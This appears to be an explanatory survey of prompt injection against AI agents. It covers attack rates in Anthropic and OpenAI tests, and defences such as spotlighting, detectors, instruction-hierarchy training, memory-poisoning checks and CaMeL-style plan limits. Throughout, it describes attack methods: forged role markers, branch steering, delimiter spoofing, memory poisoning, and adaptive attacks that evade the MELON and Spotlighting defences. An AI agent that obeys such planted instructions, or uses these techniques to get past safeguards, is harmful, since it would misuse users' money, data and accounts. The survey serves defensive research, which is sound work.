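Test results don't show how often agents encounter attacks in ordinary use. Anthropic selected its browser scenarios so that the agent would always see the injected text. Outside a test, the expected number of hijackings is

pages read × share of pages with a relevant injection × success rate per reading

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent reads 10,000 pages a month, one page in 100,000 contains an injection suited to that agent, and 2% of those injections work. The expected number of hijackings is 0.002 per agent per month, so a company running 50,000 such agents would expect 100 a month. With email, an attacker can send the injection straight to the agent instead of waiting for it to visit a page. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, sending the same message to 100,000 inboxes read by agents would hijack about 100 of them.

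Planted text on a real website shows that someone wants to influence AI readers, but not that the text is malicious or that any agent has obeyed it. On the two pages Saxton found in autumn 2026, for example, the text was only an instruction for AI readers to fetch an index file first. Counting such pages could help estimate the second term in the formula, but only after someone had separated harmful instructions from ordinary directions.

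Demonstrations are stronger evidence about products. Researchers have used an emailed invitation to turn on a boiler, and Trail of Bits used a picture to make Gemini CLI send out calendar data. Pulipaka and colleagues planted false memories in ChatGPT, which is also a live service. Each demonstration proves that an attack could work on a real system with particular settings, but not that criminals have used the method.

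A lack of reported losses is weak evidence that no losses occurred. To confirm real harm, an investigator would need records showing that the agent read the injection and what it did next, plus evidence that someone lost money, data or access as a result. Victims may not know to look for these. In most scenarios of Gray Swan's public competition, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user, and participants still succeeded thousands of times.

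### Is browser injection nearly solved?

After the release of Opus 5, The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved prompt injection in browsers. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The main evidence is that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios in the July test. The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario, and Anthropic ran the test twice, with and without the model's reasoning.

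The zero applies only to Opus 5 with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which checks what the agent reads and what it tries to do. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model reasoned first. Anthropic notes that its desktop assistant, Claude Cowork, never runs entirely without safeguards, so its users wouldn't face the 3.70% rate. But auto mode can be turned off, and the July results don't include a rate for the lighter protection that remains.

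Auto mode also worked nearly as well with much weaker models. The table gives the number of scenarios broken in the July test, with reasoning on.

| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

The safeguards would have kept the success rate of these attacks close to zero whichever model the agent used. Opus 5's own improvement matters most when an attack gets past the safeguards.

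If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the tasks people give to browser agents, a result of zero would still be consistent with a true share of vulnerable scenarios as high as about 2.3%. The scenarios weren't chosen at random, and the attacks weren't representative of everything an attacker might try. In the September version, testers had developed the attacks on Opus 4.7, an older model. An outsider with time to study auto mode could instead look for text that passes its checks.

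Earlier results are a reason for caution, because near-zero attack success rates in both coding and browser tests were followed by higher ones within months. In February, according to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, even without safeguards. In July, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on the newer Opus 4.8, and in September a stronger version of Shade succeeded in all 40 coding scenarios on Opus 5, with safeguards on. For Anthropic's browser tests, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results from April, lists one success in 148 tests of Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards. Three months later, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios. The models and tests both changed, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from better attacks.

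A better test would be to have people attack the finished product directly. Anthropic had done this for earlier models by offering rewards for successful injections, but was still setting up the programme for Opus 5 when it published the July results. The evidence supports the title of a post by Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, which is a narrower claim than that the problem is solved. Anthropic's browser agent now stops nearly all the attacks in the company's own collection when its strongest safeguards are on. It is not yet known how well the agent would resist an attacker who had trained on those safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

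## Defences at the point of input

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill in their inbox, and an attacker has planted text in the email that gives a different account number. Software can delete part of the email before the model reads it, mark the text as untrusted, or screen it for injections. Training can make the model less likely to follow the planted text. If these defences fail, a separate program can block the payment.

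### Removing text before the model reads it

The simplest filter deletes anything a human reader wouldn't see. Ordinary text extraction does this badly because it ignores styling. It let through three of the five hidden instructions on Saxton's council page. A filter that checked colours, sizes and display settings could have removed all three. It would also remove some useful material, such as menus that appear only after a click, and it wouldn't stop instructions in plain view.

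A stricter approach passes on only the facts the agent needs. In *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a separate worker agent reads each tool result. The worker returns values, such as an amount and a due date, in a fixed format, and ordinary code rejects anything that doesn't fit. The main agent never reads the raw tool result, so an injection can't stay in its context and influence later decisions.

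Injections that persist for more rounds succeed more often. In AgentDojo tasks that took four rounds, injections that reached an undefended agent in the first round succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% in the second and 5.88% in the third. Isolation alone cut the overall attack success rate to 2.19%, and further checks cut it to 0.78%. The agent completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.54% before. But a check on the format of an account number would let the attacker's through, because it is also correctly formatted.

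### Marking text as untrusted

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed spotlighting, which alters untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. They described three versions. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the text into a format such as Base64, which the model has to decode. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

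The researchers tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. The table gives approximate success rates per attempt when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents.

| Marking | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50–60% |
| Delimiting | 30% |
| Datamarking | 3% |
| Encoding | 0% |

Datamarking didn't reduce the model's scores on four standard language tests, though it is less suitable for code, where spaces can matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo performed much worse with encoding because it often decoded the text incorrectly. GPT-4 performed well on most tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. They advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can add their own and make the untrusted section appear to end early.

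Google tested a defence that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger injections, and would probably fail in some languages. If it does work this way, the model may not have learned where the text came from, and an attacker may only need wording that still works with the markers inserted.

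### Screening text with a detector

A typical detector is a small language model trained on harmless text and known injections. It checks each observation before the agent processes it, and the surrounding software blocks or flags anything suspicious. Anthropic uses classifiers of this kind in its browser extension to look for written commands, hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. In a test that gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment, the company's earlier safeguards cut the share of successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 7.6%, while its improved safeguards cut it to 1.4%.

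False alarms are the main drawback of injection detectors, because injections are rare in ordinary use. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 90% of injections but flags 1% of harmless emails. In 100,000 emails, it would catch nine of the ten injections and flag about 1,000 harmless messages, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. Raising the threshold for flagging an email would reduce false alarms but let more injections through.

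A detector also needs something to recognise, and no amount of training on suspicious wording will reveal whose account number is in a bill.

### Training the model to rank instructions

Marks that separate the user's instruction from outside data are more useful if the model has learned what they mean. StruQ, a method described in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), uses special tokens as these marks. StruQ and a later method, SecAlign, train the model to follow the instruction and ignore any commands in the data. This training requires access to the model's weights, so developers can't do it with a closed model.

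Attack success rates against StruQ and SecAlign were originally reported as near zero. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites later tests in which gradient searches adapted to each defence raised the rate to 80–100% for StruQ and, for SecAlign, to 46% on one benchmark and 88% on another. Both models also became less useful under attack.

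An instruction hierarchy has more than two levels of trust. OpenAI researchers introduced the idea in 2024, ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how they trained GPT-3.5 to follow it. OpenAI has since added a developer level between the system and the user.

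Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, starting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Taken literally, the procedure allows the model to follow an injected instruction wherever the user has left a choice open. If the user asks for a good T-shirt and a listing contains an instruction to choose shirt 4, the model can satisfy both by choosing shirt 4. The model ignores an injected instruction only when it conflicts with the user's, as when an email contains an instruction to pay a stranger and the user has allowed payments only to saved contacts.

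Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with conflicting instructions, such as a system message that forbids revealing a PIN and a user message designed to extract it. Another model wrote the conflicting message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it before each training step. A short program graded the responses.

The share of injections that the model resisted in OpenAI's internal fixed set rose from 44% to 100%. Its scores in science and mathematics barely changed, but its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%. The researchers also had to include tasks that penalised needless refusals. Without these tasks, the model's helpfulness score in safety tests was 0.613 instead of 0.773.

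The ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that because training gives text with a privileged label more influence, it also helps an attacker whose text wrongly gets that label. One attack it cites, ChatInject, forges role markers inside a tool result.

### Why results against fixed attacks mislead

An attacker who knows the defence can keep changing the text until something works, and a fixed test doesn't account for this. Suppose 1% of possible wordings get past a detector and hijack the agent. A test on randomly chosen wordings would measure an attack success rate of about 1%, but an attacker who tried 300 independent wordings would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding one that works, which they could then reuse.

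Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For Spotlighting, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones, although the version Nasr and colleagues describe used delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against.

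MELON, a detector they attacked, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injection. An automated search with no information about MELON still found injections that worked in 76% of cases, because some of them happened to trigger the harmful call only when the real request was present. When they gave the search details of MELON, it produced injections that instructed the agent to ignore them when summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

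The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Participants collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

Unlike most outsiders, these attackers had large computing budgets, and their automated search received the detectors' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks. Their results show that the defences offer little protection against a determined attacker, but don't show how many real attackers would make the effort.

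Researchers were still finding the same gap in 2026. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that MELON and two other defences did well against fixed attacks on a small open model, but that adaptive attacks succeeded in up to 50% of cases. The adaptive attacks covered only 40 especially vulnerable cases, so the results for the two kinds of attack aren't fully comparable. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually got past every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, and extracted secrets. When a program checked each reply before the user received it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. This approach suits secrets because a program can search for a known password, but it has no comparable list for recognising bad purchases.

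Better training has made adaptive attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues had argued that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't generalise, and that the attacks need to adapt as the model improves. Guo and colleagues trained a model this way, then paid 127 people to attack it on the same kinds of simple task, with bonuses for success.

| Model | Tasks on which someone succeeded | Success rate per attempt |
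|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini before training | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second model checking replies | 7.1% | 0.2% |

People made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 versus 33), so a lack of effort doesn't explain the improvement. But when the researchers trained an attacker model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate gradually rose. Checking replies slowed the rise but didn't stop it.

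*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that models' resistance falls as attackers get stronger. One version of its attacker found working injections in six of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios used by Nasr and colleagues, within 25 queries per scenario, while an existing attack succeeded in two. Because the query budget was small, six is a lower limit on the number of vulnerable scenarios.

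### Protecting demonstrations and memory

A curated pool of examples that only the developer can change is the most direct protection against bad examples in the prompt, which screening web pages would not catch. It would stop an outsider from editing the examples with advICL, but the agent could no longer learn from its users' tasks. Reviewing submitted examples is a weaker safeguard because ICLAttack leaves every label correct, and human annotators judged most advICL edits to be fluent.

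An agent with a memory can't rely on a fixed pool, so its builder has to control what it saves. Dash and colleagues tested whether existing injection defences could detect attempted memory poisoning. They separated inputs with a recognisable pattern, such as a command to remember something, from inputs that looked like ordinary facts or records.

| Defence | Detected, recognisable pattern | Detected, ordinary appearance | Harmless inputs flagged |
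|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model, did best but still missed more than half of the poisoned inputs that looked ordinary. DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than poisoned ones. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its overall detection rate from 38.3% to 47.7%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

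Dash and colleagues recommend moving the check to the point where the agent writes to memory. The software can then check whether the source has the authority to change this kind of record, which is easier than judging whether the text looks malicious. For example, a web page might be allowed to supply a shop's opening hours but not the user's preferred bank account. The software would also store each record's provenance (where it came from) so that it could later rank records from untrusted sources lower or exclude them.

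They propose these measures without testing them. An agent can easily lose provenance when it summarises a long session, because one sentence of the summary may combine the user's words with a claim from a web page. Provenance also wouldn't expose a malicious customer who adds records through an ordinary account, as in MINJA, unless the software tracked individual users. Strict rules about writing to memory would keep the agent from storing some legitimate memories, including preferences that the user expressed only in an email.

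Another defence limits the influence of each retrieved item. Instead of placing seven records in one prompt, the software asks the model to answer seven times, using one record each time, and takes the most common answer. A poisoned record then controls only one vote. Suppose c records support the right answer and r support the most popular wrong one. If an attacker replaces m of the records that support the right answer with ones that support the wrong one, the result stays correct as long as

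c − r > 2m

| Votes without tampering (right to wrong) | Poisoned records | Votes with tampering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | 3 | 4 to 3 | Right |
| 7 to 0 | 4 | 3 to 4 | Wrong |
| 5 to 2 | 1 | 4 to 3 | Right |
| 5 to 2 | 2 | 3 to 4 | Wrong |

A vote among seven records can tolerate three poisoned records if the clean records all agree, but only one if the clean vote is 5 to 2.

The risk depends on the share of poisoned records among those the agent retrieves, which can be much higher than their share of the memory. In the MemoryGraft experiment, poisoned records made up 9.1% of the memory but 47.9% of the records retrieved. If each of seven retrieved records had an independent 9.1% chance of being poisoned, the attacker would control a majority only 0.2% of the time. With a 47.9% chance each, this rises to 45%. AgentPoison's trigger phrases also work by raising the share of poisoned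 records retrieved.

Voting also takes seven model calls instead of one, and it fails when the answer requires facts from two records. Voting works better for questions with short answers than for long sequences of actions, which may differ in harmless ways and so have no clear majority.

Shi and colleagues apply a similar separation to poisoned tool descriptions. When a proposed tool call doesn't fit the user's request, their Tool-Guard system moves that tool into a separate group. The model then plans its next action twice, each time with the descriptions from only one group, and the software chooses between the results. A poisoned description in one group therefore can't influence how the agent uses a tool in the other. In their tests, Tool-Guard reduced successful attacks to a negligible level and used about 50% more tokens than an undefended agent.

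### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that marking, detection and training are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted program that others can trick into misusing its powers. The safest course is then to limit those powers. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, for example, advises users to keep the company's browser agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require a login.

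CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, sets limits for each task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Before anyone opens the email, a planning model turns the user's request into a short program listing the steps to take. This model never reads untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Anything calculated from an untrusted value is also untrusted.

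For the electricity bill, the plan might be to read the email, extract the amount, and pay the electricity company's saved account. Planted text can't add a second payment, because the plan is already fixed and the model that reads the text can't call the payment tool. If the plan takes the account number from the email, a rule on data flow can stop the transfer:

allow send_money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source

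The rule applies however convincing the email is. It would block the fake bill that got past GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' tests, but it would also block an honest bill from a new supplier. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the payment. Narisetty and colleagues warn that users who get too many of these requests may stop reading them.

The T-shirt request is different because the agent has to base its choice on what sellers write.

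| | Paying the bill | Choosing a T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the plan | Read the bill, then make one payment | Compare listings, then buy one shirt |
| Taken from untrusted text | Amount, perhaps the account number | Prices, descriptions and reviews |
| What a rule can require | Money goes only to a saved account | The shirt costs under £20 and comes from this shop |
| What the attacker can still do | Make the payment fail | Make a worse shirt win |

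Fake reviews may lead the model that reads the listings to return shirt 4 instead of shirt 2. The program then follows its plan and buys shirt 4. A rule against choices based on untrusted text would block this purchase, but it would also block every other purchase. CaMeL's stated scope excludes attacks that only change what a model writes, such as a misleading summary.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injections of the kind it is designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Its designers showed that an attacker could still leak information indirectly, for instance by causing an error that reveals a private value.

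A fixed plan is harder to write for an agent that operates a computer from screenshots, because the screen's contents aren't known in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner prepare branches for likely situations, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The plans had about 40 branches each, compared with four on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that ran without this protection.

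Attackers can also exploit the plan's branches. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an attacker can disguise an advert as one, and the agent will click on it and open the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) responds by giving each branch a list of permitted destinations and tools, so the step that closes a cookie notice can't open an unlisted site. The biased T-shirt choice is harder to stop this way, because every shirt in the shop is a permitted destination.

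Few researchers have tested such designs against adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues tried one handwritten adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. The agent ran on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
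| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a routine step to get the model that writes Progent's permissions to allow it. The disguise may also have made the agent less likely to carry out the action, which would explain why the attack did worse than the standard one. The researchers describe the result as preliminary and didn't try attacks that use only permitted actions. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

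### Is injection a form of social engineering?

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argued that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a criminal tricks a person into giving away money or information. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email discussed a company restructuring, listed some plausible tasks, and claimed that the assistant had permission to send an employee's details to an outside service. The attack worked in 50% of tests with a particular user request.

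OpenAI argues that detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits the size of refunds and flags suspicious cases. For ChatGPT, OpenAI looks for places where untrusted content could lead to a dangerous action, such as sending data to a third party. A safeguard called Safe Url is designed to detect when the agent is about to send out information from the conversation. It then blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

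OpenAI had made a similar comparison between prompt injection and social engineering in December 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called it misleading. Social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas injection exploits a technical flaw in how models process text. Companies can train staff to spot scams, but users can't repair a model. In The Decoder's view, the comparison shifts responsibility from the developer to the user, or makes the failures seem acceptable because people get fooled too.

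Attacks on agents can also do damage on a larger scale than attacks on human workers. A suspicious worker can warn the others, but copies of an agent share the same weaknesses. Wen and colleagues note that an attacker can plant instructions on many pages and compromise many agents without contacting any of them. A £50 limit on refunds made without approval would contain the damage from one deceived worker, but a message that works on 10,000 copies of an agent could still cost £500,000.

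This weakens the comparison more than it weakens OpenAI's advice. Limits on what an agent can do help whether the weakness is technical or psychological, but they have to apply to all the copies together, as a cap on total refunds per hour would. Shared weaknesses also have one advantage for the defender, since a developer who finds a successful attack can update every copy at once.
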